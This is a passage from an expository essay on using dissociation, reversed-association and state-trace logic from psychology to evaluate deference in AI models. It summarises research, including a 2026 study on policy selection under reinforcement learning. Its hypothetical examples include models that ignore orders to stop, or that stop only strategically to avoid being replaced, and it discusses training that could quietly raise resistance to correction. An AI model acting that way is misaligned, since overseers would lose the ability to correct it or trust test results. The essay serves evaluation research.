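A version with a weight of 4.4 defers 90% of the time in A and 10% in B. It switches files readily because it needs the right one, and it carries on when told to stop. A version with a weight of 0 defers 10% of the time in A and 90% in B. It seldom redoes the work, but it usually stops when told because it has no reason to continue. This is a clear crossover between two versions that differ only in the value of one weight.

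An evaluator who knew about *w* could predict the result, but nobody has a list of the variables that training has changed. A crossover in deference is therefore weaker evidence than a crossover in memory or reading. It rules out a single variable only if the evaluator has reason to think that no variable would raise deference in one condition and lower it in the other.

### Reversed association

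Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that does not need this assumption. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also objected that researchers who relied on dissociations were assuming *selective influence*, roughly the idea that an experimenter can change one process without affecting the others. They thought most psychologists at the time would reject that idea.

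Their alternative was the *reversed association*, which they defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. A relation is monotonic if it never changes direction: as one score rises, the other never falls, or else it never rises. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, break the definition down into two findings. Applied to a model, with *a* and *b* as a version's rates of deference in conditions A and B, the findings are:

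- a pair of versions in which the one with the higher *a* also has the higher *b*; and
- a pair of versions in which the one with the higher *a* has the lower *b*.

The pairs may have a version in common, so three versions can be enough.

To prove that one variable cannot produce both findings, suppose that a single variable *x* determines *a* and *b*, and that each is monotonic in *x*.

1. If *a* and *b* both rise with *x*, or both fall, then any change in *x* that raises *a* cannot lower *b*. No pair of versions can show opposite differences.
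2. If one rises with *x* and the other falls, then any change in *x* that raises *a* cannot also raise *b*. No pair can show differences in the same direction.

In either case one of the findings is impossible, so data that contain both rule out a single variable with monotonic effects.

The accounts example has only the second finding so far. Suppose the developers add two versions, one from before and one from after some general training in following instructions.

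| Version | Defers in A | Defers in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |

Version 4 defers more than version 3 in both conditions. The weight on finishing the task cannot explain this, because changing that weight raises deference in one condition and lowers it in the other. A general strength of deference would explain versions 3 and 4 but not versions 1 and 2. The two variables together explain all four. If we add a general strength *d* to the exponent's bracket in each formula, versions 1 and 2 have a *d* of 0 and the weights given above. Versions 3 and 4 both have a weight of 2.2, with a *d* of about −0.4 for version 3 and 1.4 for version 4.

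Each of the two findings has to be larger than chance would be likely to produce, and the less certain one limits how strong the conclusion can be. Twenty versions make 190 pairs, some of which could show both findings by chance, so it is safer to name the pairs in advance or use a test that considers all the versions together.

### Plotting one condition against the other

*State-trace analysis*, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots each version as a point on a single graph, with its score in one condition on the horizontal axis and its score in the other on the vertical axis.

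In such a plot, the two points in DD1 lie on opposite sides of the diagonal where the scores are equal. In a crossover, the line joining the two points slopes downward. In a reversed association, the line slopes upward for some pairs of points and downward for others.

Patients P and Q, at (95, 70) and (5, 20), are on opposite sides of the diagonal, but the line between them rises, and a patient with any intermediate amount of damage would fall on the same rising curve. In the accounts example, changing the weight alone moves a version along a straight line from the top left of the plot to the bottom right. Version 3 lies below that line and version 4 above it.

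In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) distinguish four shapes of plot. The points may fall on one curve that always rises or always falls, on one curve that changes direction, on two separate curves, or across an area. Under weak conditions, mainly that a small change in a variable produces a small change in the scores, one variable can produce only a single curve. Two or more variables can produce any of the four shapes.

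Sometimes the plot is inconclusive. *State-Trace Analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) points out that two groups of points must overlap on at least one axis for a researcher to tell whether they follow the same curve. If one group of models defers between 10% and 30% of the time in both conditions and another group between 70% and 90%, a single rising curve could easily pass through both. The evaluator would need model versions with intermediate scores.

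### Testing for a single curve

Real scores contain error, so they never lie exactly on a curve. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) used a statistical test that finds the best-fitting set of scores in which the experimental conditions come in the same order on both tasks. The test then simulates many experiments in which that common order is true. If the simulated data rarely fit as badly as the real data, the researcher rejects the single-variable explanation.

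In one of their examples, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, with or without time pressure. Under pressure, validity affected people's judgments less and the believability of the conclusions affected them more. The original researchers took this as a sign of two kinds of thinking, one fast and one slow. Stephens and colleagues plotted judgments under pressure against judgments without it. The points for the four kinds of argument fell close to a single rising curve, which a single variable, such as the perceived strength of the argument, could explain.

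They also reanalysed 63 datasets from 28 papers on how people learn to sort objects into categories. Supporters of a two-system theory had cited these papers as evidence that people use one system to learn rules they can put into words and another to learn categories that are harder to describe. They could reject a single underlying variable in only 10 of the datasets. Many of the original analyses relied on the assumption that equal changes in an underlying variable produce equal changes in the score. This assumption fails if the relationship is an S-shaped curve, because the same change then affects the score much more in the middle of the range than near the ends.

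The other 53 datasets do not prove that people have only one system. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that two variables might have affected both tasks in the same way, and that some of the experiments may have been too small to detect a second variable. Ashby and Bamber object to the claim that the dissociations had disappeared. A rising curve rules out a crossover, but it is compatible with any number of single dissociations, and almost all of these studies had predicted single dissociations. The objection is correct, but most of the datasets are still not evidence against a single variable.

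Evidence for a second variable can also be fragile. Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, reanalysed an experiment on memory load and found that the plotted results seemed to require two variables. In three modified replications, they found evidence of only one. Stephens and colleagues mention another result that seemed to require two variables, which later work traced to averaging over subgroups of learners.

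Averaging could easily mislead an evaluator of language models. Suppose a single variable places every training run on a rising curve through (0, 0), (40, 85) and (100, 100). One training method always produces a run at (40, 85). Another leaves half its runs at (0, 0) and half at (100, 100), so its average is (50, 50). The second method has the higher average in condition A and the lower one in condition B, so the averages cross over even though no two runs do. Feng and colleagues found that real runs can differ nearly this much, so the plot should show each run as its own point.

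### Effects that change direction

The proof for reversed association assumes that a variable's effect on each score never changes direction, although the variable may raise one score and lower the other. Ashby and Bamber show how easily this assumption can fail. In one of their tasks, people sort striped patterns by a single feature, such as stripe width. In the other, they must weigh width and orientation equally. Let *w* now be the share of attention a person gives to width. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, performance on the first task improves throughout, while performance on the second improves until *w* = 0.5 and then declines.

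When *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores go up. When it rises from 0.5 to 1, the first score goes up and the second goes down. This is a reversed association, even though only attention has changed. Ashby and Bamber calculated the plot with four variants of a standard model of categorisation, and in each case varying attention alone produced a curve that changed direction.

Deference might behave like this too. A model that gives little weight to finishing its task might stop when told to. One that gives it moderate weight might ignore the order and carry on. One that gives it very large weight might also stop, because it expects that open resistance would lead its developers to replace it with a model that would never do the task. The rates of deference in the two conditions of the accounts example might then be as follows.

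| Weight on finishing | Accepts the right file (A) | Stops when told (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 80% |

Deference rises in A and falls in B as the variable goes from low to moderate, then rises in both as it goes from moderate to high. An evaluator who trusted the proof would conclude that at least two variables had changed, even though only one had.

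In *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) defend the assumption that increasing a hidden variable always moves a score in the same direction. They argue that without some such assumption, researchers could learn nothing about the variable from an experiment, because a rise in the score might mean that the variable had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They also regard many violations as a sign of a badly chosen measure. For example, when people try to detect a faint signal, a growing readiness to say "yes" first raises and then lowers the percentage of correct answers. But it steadily raises both correct detections and false alarms, so a researcher can record those two instead.

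The same remedy works for some tests of deference. For instance, recording obedience to legitimate orders separately from obedience to a stranger's orders avoids a turn that scoring correct responses could produce. It would not help with a model that stops for strategic reasons, because the turn is then in the behaviour itself.

An evaluator can look for such changes of direction directly, for example by using the graded system prompts from the follow-up to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' work to raise or lower a tendency in steps. If deference in either condition changes direction across these steps, a reversed association no longer rules out a single variable. If it doesn't, it is safer to assume that deference moves in only one direction, but only over the range the prompts covered and only if they changed the tendency in question.

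With enough points, a curve that changes direction can also be distinguished from a scatter. Dunn and colleagues say that monotonicity makes state-trace analysis easier but is not essential to it, and Ashby and Bamber agree. Psychologists seldom have enough points to do without assuming monotonicity. Evaluators can produce dozens of versions of a model by changing prompts or training, so they may be able to rely on the assumption less.

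### Counting variables and counting mechanisms

Even a convincing plot shows only how many underlying quantities affected the two measures. Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannon on a level plain. The experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and records the ball's maximum height, time in the air and distance travelled. If air resistance is negligible, height and time both depend only on the ball's initial vertical speed, so plotting one against the other gives a single rising curve. Distance also depends on the horizontal speed, so the points in a plot of distance against height spread over an area.

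The physics clearly involves two variables, but people could still disagree about the number of processes. One person might count a single process, governed by Newton's laws. Another might count two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third might also count two, but mean the vertical motion, which gravity affects, and the horizontal motion, which it doesn't. This disagreement is about the meaning of the word "process", so no further measurement of the ball would settle it.

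Yeates and colleagues found a similar problem with artificial neural networks. They trained small networks to predict sequences built from groups of three symbols. The third symbol always matched the first in one task and always differed from it in the other. They plotted learning on one task against learning on the other at seven stages of training. Networks with a learning rate of 0.15 followed a different curve from networks with a learning rate of 0.4.

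The networks produced two curves, which are usually taken as evidence of two processes, even though they had the same design and learned by the same rule. This surprised Yeates and colleagues, because they had changed only one setting. Ashby and Bamber's analysis makes the result less puzzling, since both the learning rate and the amount of training varied across the plot. A simpler network produced a single curve under the same two learning rates, so a second variable does not always produce a second curve.

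Ashby and Bamber also prove a general result about two kinds of model. They define a single-system model as one in which changing any variable affects both tasks or neither. A multiple-systems model contains at least two such systems, and some variables affect one of them but not another. If a model of one kind can produce a plot, some model of the other kind can produce it too, unless the plot has a horizontal or vertical stretch, in which one score changes while the other stays exactly the same.

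The exception is hard to use because an evaluator would have to show that a change in training altered deference in condition A and had no effect at all in condition B. Even with 1,000 trials for each version, a small effect in B could go undetected. A reversed association in deference is therefore good evidence that the versions differ in at least two ways. These might be two separate policies or two features of one policy, such as its general strength and the weight it gives to finishing the task.

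### Linked processes

Dunn and Kirsner had drawn the stronger conclusion that a reversed association could occur only if the processes behind the two tasks were functionally independent, meaning that the level of one does not determine the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample.

Suppose one process has level *p* and another has level −*p*², which falls as *p* rises from 0. The score on Task I is the sum of the two levels, *p* − *p*², and the score on Task II is *p*. An increase in either process would raise the Task I score if the other stayed the same, but it can't, because both levels depend on *p*. The slope of *p* − *p*² is 1 − 2*p*, so the Task I score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and falls after that.

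| First process (*p*) | Second process (−*p*²) | Task I (*p* − *p*²) | Task II (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, the Task I score falls while the Task II score rises. So the data contain a reversed association, even though *p* determines every score in the table.

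Training could link two tendencies in this way. As training continues, a model might get steadily better at recognising corrections, while its willingness to abandon what it is doing falls at an increasing rate. Deference that depends on both would first rise and then fall. Dunn and Kirsner regarded linked processes as indistinguishable from a single process, but Kadlec and van Rooij maintain that two processes are still two even if one determines the other. The distinction matters to developers because they might find a way to train one tendency without the other.

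A reversed association does imply independent processes if each task depends on only one process of its own and any link between the processes keeps the same direction. Linked processes would then behave like a single variable with monotonic effects, which the proof has already excluded. Kadlec and van Rooij warn that tasks often share processes, so a researcher cannot assume that each task has its own. They also note that if every effect and every link is positive, a crossover is enough to reject a single process, without a reversed association. The weight on finishing a task, for example, would break this condition.

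The same results can therefore support different conclusions, depending on what the evaluator is prepared to assume about the directions of the effects.

| Pattern across versions of a model | Assumption | What the evaluator may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite gaps, but one version defers more in both conditions | A variable moves deference in the same direction in both conditions | Nothing |
| Crossover | A variable moves deference in the same direction in both conditions | A single variable |
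| Crossover | A variable may raise deference in one condition and lower it in the other | Nothing |
| Reversed association | Within each condition, a variable's effect never changes direction | A single variable |
| Reversed association | In addition, each condition depends on one process of its own, and any link between the processes keeps the same direction | A single variable, and two linked processes |
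| Reversed association | A variable's effect may change direction within a condition | Nothing, unless the points are too scattered for a single turning curve |

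## Trying the method on systems whose construction is known

Researchers can check dissociation logic on a circuit or a simulated network because they know how the system was built, whereas neuropsychologists have no such design to check against for a patient's mind. They damage the system in various ways, record which tasks fail, infer its parts as a neuropsychologist would, and compare the result with the actual design. Most people who have tried this were looking for cases in which the inference fails, so their results show how it can go wrong but not how often it does.

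### Allergies and blisters

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, begins with the digestive system, which anatomists know well. People digest prawns and peanuts with the same system, yet one person can be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. The difference presumably lies in some chemical details late in the process. Someone who knew only about the two allergies might wrongly conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

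The double dissociation here correctly indicates that each food involves something the other does not, but it is a mistake to infer that this difference is large.

In another of Chater's examples, both tasks use the same parts of the body. An athlete blistered by throwing the javelin may still be able to put the shot, and one blistered by putting the shot may still be able to throw the javelin. Both events use the whole hand and most of the body, but they press on the skin in different places and to different degrees.

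In Chater's last example, two tasks normally use the same limbs, but injuries can cause opposite failures because the tasks have different substitutes. Healthy people stand up and use their favoured hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone whose favoured hand is injured can't write but can pick fruit with the other hand. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick the fruit. A language model might also have substitutes. If retraining had weakened its response to orders as such, it might still stop when an order to stop came with a good reason, but carry on when the order came alone.

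Chater still accepts that even a single dissociation in a patient, such as KF's, can be powerful evidence against theories that cannot reproduce it. He objects to treating a double dissociation as a general sign of separate systems, regardless of which theories are being tested.

### A network that learned to read

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested the inference on a simulated neural network. The results to explain came from two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder marked by errors of meaning like GR's. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. This suggested that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

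The network came from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), and Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes its construction. Activity passed from 32 letter units through a hidden layer (units between input and output) to 98 units for features of meaning. It then passed through another hidden layer to 61 units for speech sounds. A set of clean-up units exchanged activity with the meaning units and pulled a roughly correct pattern towards a meaning the network had learned. Each hidden layer and each set of clean-up units had only ten units. The network learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

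Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, which depended more on these direct connections. Concrete words, with their many features, relied heavily on the clean-up units for meaning, so removing connections to those units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Damage to the network could therefore reproduce the impairments of both CAV and PW, although every part of the network took part in reading both kinds of word.

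This was only the average result. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that in Plaut's simulations random damage at either site could produce either deficit. Two lesions of the same size at the same site removed different connections. If one removed the connections that the concrete words needed most, the network would do worse on those words, even at the site where damage usually impaired abstract words. With so few words and hidden units, chance could easily outweigh the average tendency.

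Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer. One set of connections linked letters directly to features of meaning, and another linked the features to one another. The researchers trained ten versions of the network on 80 words, made ten copies of each version, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one of the two sets. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among features produced disproportionate deficits only for concrete words. The researchers counted any difference between the two kinds of word, so some of the opposite deficits were small, and they would have found fewer if they had required a significant difference.

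### Lesions that differ by luck

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, measured how much chance can contribute to double dissociations. Their network learned to turn the sound of an English noun into its plural and the sound of a verb into its past tense. It had a single route for both regular and irregular forms, from 130 input units through 200 hidden units to 160 output units. Some theorists believe people instead use a rule for regular forms such as "houses" and a separate memory for irregular ones such as "mice", and patients with opposite deficits seemed to support this view.

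Juola and Plunkett deleted a random 3% of the connections in one trained network and tested it on the words it had learned. They did this 1,065 times, always starting from the same undamaged network, so the damaged networks were like 1,065 patients who had been identical before equally severe injuries. For each kind of word, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, and a few did very little or a great deal. Some left irregular nouns nearly intact and badly impaired regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Such opposite pairs were easy to find in most comparisons between kinds of word, though few lesions spared irregular verbs and severely impaired regular ones.

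The number of test items probably contributed. The undamaged network knew only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns, so each noun was worth five percentage points. If each of those nouns had an independent 80% chance of surviving a lesion, the score would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. For the more than 700 regular verbs the network knew, the standard deviation would be less than 2 points. An evaluator who tests deference with 20 prompts in one condition and several hundred in the other would have a similar problem.

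A researcher who concluded from these crossovers that the lesions differed in more than severity would have been right, because each lesion had removed a different selection from about 58,000 connections. But it would have been wrong to conclude further that the network had one part for nouns and another for verbs.

Neurologists tend to write up only their surprising cases. Juola and Plunkett point out that with a network, a researcher can repeat the damage until the whole distribution of outcomes is visible and then judge how typical a striking case is.

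### What happens as networks grow

All these networks were tiny compared with a brain or a language model. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) examined how much this mattered. Bullinaria and Chater trained a network with 16 hidden units on strings of eight binary digits. The network had to copy 224 of the 256 possible strings exactly. For the other 32, in which the first four digits were all the same, it had to copy the first five digits and flip the last three.

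| Damage | Errors on the copying rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the weights together | 0% | 97% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0% |

Damaging two single connections was enough to produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater traced such results to a few crucial units and connections that had a large influence on the output but performed no identifiable function on their own. Rescaling all the weights, which affects the whole network evenly, impaired only the exceptions.

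In later work, which Bullinaria reviews, the two researchers found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as a network spread its processing over more units. Regular items still tended to survive longer than irregular ones. Bullinaria attributes this to how networks learn. Training a reading network on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", because the two words need the same changes to the weights, while training on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" worse. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, which leaves their outputs further from the point of error, so it takes more damage to make them wrong.

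Size matters because each unit has less influence in a larger network. An output unit adds up the contributions of all the hidden units. In a network with 30 hidden units, Bullinaria found many single contributions that were larger than the total, with others cancelling them out, so losing one unit could reverse the answer. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before such accidents disappear.

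Bullinaria also denies that Plaut's result contradicts this picture. On this reading, one of the two lesion sites matters more for abstract words and the other for concrete words, so damage to each produces an ordinary single dissociation. The only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two sites modules. This explains the average effects well but not the opposite deficits from a single site, which look like accidents of the network's small size. The results from Malharin and colleagues' simpler network may be accidents of size too, because its words had at most four letters, so each feature of meaning received direct input through only a few connections.

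Even so, Bullinaria produced a crossover in a fully distributed network with 100 hidden units. Irregular items appeared about 30 times as often in training as regular ones, which made the two about equally robust. Light damage then mainly impaired the regular items, and heavy damage the irregular ones. To get a crossover, Bullinaria also had to combine two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. Language has a similar balance between frequency and regularity, because irregular words that people seldom use tend to die out or become regular, so the training setup is less contrived than it sounds. Training data for deference could have such a balance too, with many inconsistent examples for one condition and a few consistent ones for another.

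A network's size can also hide specialized parts that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 perform only long multiplication, another 100 perform only long division, and the rest serve both. A small lesion might damage only one group, but if a lesion removes 40 units at random, the chance that it misses either group entirely is only about 1 in 100,000. Nearly every patient would lose some of both abilities, so a researcher would see an association. A dissociation is more likely if units with the same function lie close together and the damage is local. Failure to find a double dissociation in a large system is therefore weak evidence that it has only one mechanism.

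### Two circuits

The networks discussed so far had no sharp divisions to find. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) examined a system that did have separate parts, but the inference from double dissociation still identified the wrong ones. A control signal switched the system between two tasks. In repetition, it had to output each letter of a stream of *a*s and *b*s as it arrived. In rehearsal, it had to keep producing one letter and ignore everything that came later. Of 30 different lesions, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both.

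The system was a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory. Its seven logic gates fall roughly into two groups. One group lets the input through or blocks it, and the other holds the current value in a loop. Both groups take part in both tasks, so anyone who knew the design would expect damage to either group to impair both tasks. The double dissociation therefore counts against this description, even though it is the closest to the truth. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the design would probably draw a box for repetition, a box for rehearsal, and a third that chooses between them, whose failure would explain the 16 lesions that abolished both tasks.

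The inference fails here because it treats damage as a loss of capacity, which a single number can measure. A damaged logic gate may always output 0, always output 1, or copy one of its inputs. Suppose a gate should pass the input only while the control signal is on, but damage makes it copy the input all the time. Repetition still works because it needs the input to pass, but rehearsal fails because new letters can overwrite the stored one. Another fault in the same gate, no more severe, might have quite different effects.

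Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a larger test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. This had no effect in a little under half the cases, and in about as many it stopped all three games from running. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game.

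The chip's designers built it to carry out general instructions, such as adding two numbers, and the games used those instructions in different ways. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed served some small operation that the other two games could do without, and a fourth game might have needed it too. The usual inference, that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, would therefore be wrong. Jonas and Kording controlled the damage completely and recorded its effects perfectly, so better data of the same kind would not have helped them.

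### One setting that switches between two tasks

In another paper, Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, described a network that could draw either a spiral or a closed loop. It calculated a series of numbers by the rule

*x*(*n* + 1) = *λ* · *x*(*n*) · (1 − *x*(*n* − 1))

and plotted each number against the one before. The series has a resting value of 1 − 1/*λ*. Near this value and with *λ* close to 2, every step multiplies the distance from it by about √(*λ* − 1). If *λ* is below 2, the distance shrinks and the points spiral inwards. If *λ* is above 2, it grows until the points settle into a loop.

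The network used *λ* = 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Ganis and Chater spread the calculation over large groups of units, so that no single unit mattered much. Damage that weakened the feedback by 5% lowered 2.05 to about 1.95, and the network could draw only spirals. Damage that strengthened it by 5% raised 1.95 to about 2.05, and the network could draw only loops. Damage therefore produced a double dissociation in a fully distributed system by raising or lowering a single number.

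Ganis and Chater suggest checking for such systems by asking for both tasks at once, since a network with a single setting cannot do both. They admit that a failure would be hard to interpret, because nobody can draw a spiral and a loop at the same time with one hand.

### Alice and Bob

The closest test for language models also involves a switch. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built two policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and then trained it further. They used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each one. The questions were identical in both sets, so any difference in scores had to come from the label.

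The researchers named the two policies Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly in set A and refuses in set B, and Bob does the reverse. Every response opens with the policy's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", to show which policy produced it. They wrote four responses to each of 375 questions, one for every combination of policy and label. After training on these 1,500 examples, the model called itself Alice about half the time and Bob the rest. When the researchers started its response with "I am Alice", it answered in set A and refused in set B, and with "I am Bob" it did the reverse.

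The researchers then trained the mixed model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions from set A, rewarding correct answers whatever name the model used. Over five repeats, average accuracy on set A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On set B, which had the same questions, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now nearly always called itself Alice. When the researchers trained the mixed model on set B instead, it came to call itself Bob, and its accuracy on set A fell to 0.

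Three other models gave the same result, with accuracy on set B falling to 0 in each. In the largest, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on set A rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The effect also appeared in a version without labels, where Alice answered ARC-Easy questions and refused questions from RACE-Middle, a reading comprehension test, and Bob did the reverse. Training on RACE-Middle raised accuracy on that test from 0.17 to 0.34 and reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 0.37 to 0.

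The policies did not need names either. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model to answer questions in set A and refuse those in set B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then trained it only on set B, rewarding correct answers but not the use of Chinese. Accuracy rose from 38% to 87% on set B and fell from 55% to 11% on set A. The share of set A responses with Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%.

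### How training selects a policy

Barzdukas and colleagues call this process *policy selection*. In their idealised account, the model's response *y* to a prompt *x* comes from a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ πᵢ(*y* | *x*), where *w*ᵢ = e^*η*ᵢ / Σ e^*η*ⱼ.

Here πᵢ is one of the policies and *w*ᵢ is the probability that the model uses it. The formula for *w*ᵢ is the *softmax* function, which turns any list of scores *η* into probabilities that add up to 1. Training can change the scores but not the policies. If policy *i* earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ in training, the mixture earns *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Raising one score makes its own policy more probable and all the others less so, and the calculus gives

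rate of change of *η*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

A policy's score therefore rises when it earns more than the current average and falls when it earns less. Suppose Alice and Bob each answer questions in only one set and get 60% of those right. In training on set A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. With equal weights the average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. As training continues, Alice's weight approaches 1.

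| Weight on Alice | Correct in set A | Correct in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 45% | 15% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |

In preliminary runs, the researchers sampled responses in proportion to their probability, and accuracy in set A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, as in the table. In the main experiment, accuracy started at 0.40 because they always took the most probable next token, so a name that was only slightly more probable than the others was chosen every time.

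The formula gives each policy one weight for all prompts, so a change made in set A carries over to set B. A real model could instead have learned to choose a name separately for each label, and then training on set A would not have changed the choice in set B. The fall to 0 in set B is evidence that the model chose names in much the same way for both sets.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about the idealised account. Every policy that earns less than the maximum reward in training eventually disappears. Among policies that tie for the maximum, one that starts with more weight keeps gaining relative to the others. It earns no more reward than the tied policies it displaces, and it may behave much worse outside training than one of them would.

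The effect also appeared with more than two policies. The researchers trained a model to mix 20 policies, one for each possible set of three labels out of six, with each policy answering under its own three. Reinforcement learning under A, D and F raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and reduced it to 0 under B, C and E. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the questions with years. The policies stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026, so none answered in 2027. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy in each of those years, but accuracy in 2027 stayed at 0.

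The researchers built separable policies into these models. The experiments show that training on one condition can ruin behaviour in another without removing any ability, but they do not show that ordinary training produces such models. If it does, training a model to defer in one condition could make it less corrigible in another. For example, developers might find that a model accepts correction half the time in condition A and train it further in A. If the policy that defers most in A also resists correction in B, this training would increase resistance in B while every test in A showed an improvement.

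### What the scores alone would suggest

A tester might have only the accuracy of each version and know nothing about Alice and Bob. Comparing the mixed model with the version trained on set A, this tester might conclude that training on A had destroyed the ability to answer B questions. Adding the version trained on set B would produce a perfect crossover, and the tester might infer one ability for A questions and another for B questions. Both conclusions are wrong, because the A and B questions are the same.

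A more careful tester would ask whether one variable could have opposite effects in the two sets. The weight on Alice is such a variable, so the crossover does not rule out a single cause. The tester could learn more by including the original Gemma model. It scored 65%, presumably in both sets because they differ only in the label, so it did better than the mixed model in both. The version trained on A did better than the mixed model in A and worse in B. These comparisons form a reversed association, from which the tester could correctly infer that the versions differ in at least two ways. They differ in whether they have learned to refuse and in which policy they use, but the tester could not identify these differences from the scores.

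The number of mechanisms in the mixed model depends on the meaning of the word.

| Meaning of "mechanism" | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The skill of answering the questions | One | Both sets contain the same questions |
| A policy | Two | Supplying the name "Alice" or "Bob" reverses where the model answers and where it refuses |
| A selector, which decides which policy the model uses | One | Training on set A changes the choice of name in set B too |
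| A set of weights | Unknown | The researchers measured only the model's outputs |

The best evidence that the skill survives comes from a version in which the policies gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. In set B, Alice had to give the letter after the correct one, so that A became B and D became A. After training on set A, accuracy in set B was 15%. A model that had lost the skill and guessed among the four options would have scored about 25%. A model that still picked the right answer 65% of the time and then moved on one letter would be correct only when its first choice was the letter before the correct one. If its errors were spread evenly over the other three letters, that would happen about 12% of the time. The observed 15% is much closer to 12% than to the 25% expected from guessing.

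It is less certain that there are two policies, because a single rule could produce the same responses. The model might choose a name and then answer only if the name matches the label. Alice and Bob would then be two settings of one policy, and no score in the experiment distinguishes this from two separately learned policies.

It is also uncertain whether Bob survives training on set A. Barzdukas and colleagues say that training changes which policy the model expresses, but after the reinforcement learning they scored only responses the model had started itself, and nearly all of those began as Alice. A tester could ask a question from set B and start the model's response with "I am Bob". If the model then answered correctly, Bob would have survived and the training would have changed the selector. If it refused, the training would have changed Bob's policy as well.

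## Changing the situation: several tests of one explanation

Starting a response with "I am Bob" would be a useful test because two explanations that fit all the earlier scores predict different results for it. Psychologists call a set of such tests *converging operations*. Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen introduced the term in 1956 for two or more experimental procedures that together let a researcher choose between the possible explanations of a result, or at least rule some out.

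Their article dealt with operationism, a doctrine of the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations for measuring it, and psychologists embraced this idea far more eagerly than physicists did. On a narrow reading, "deference" would mean whatever one shutdown test measures, and nobody could ask whether the test had measured something else. *Operationism again* summarises Grace's 2001 argument that psychologists had wrongly taken Bridgman to mean that a single operation was enough to define a concept. In Grace's account, the move to multiple measures in the 1950s, including Garner, Hake and Eriksen's article, corrected the mistake.

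### Seeing a word and saying it

Garner, Hake and Eriksen wanted to separate what a person perceives from how the person responds. Research on *perceptual defence*, a supposed failure to perceive disturbing things, shows why this is difficult. *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense* (Natsoulas, 1965) discusses several attempts to find converging operations for perceptual defence, where the rival explanation is that people's responses are biased.

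Suppose an experimenter flashes a word on a screen, for longer each time, until the viewer can report it. In this invented example, viewers need 50 milliseconds for a neutral word and 80 for a vulgar one. They may take longer to perceive the vulgar word, or they may perceive it just as quickly but wait until they are certain before saying it.

The experimenter could repeat the test with other vulgar words, but both explanations predict the same delay again. The effect of a result on the odds between two explanations is

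odds after = odds before × P(result | perception) / P(result | response).

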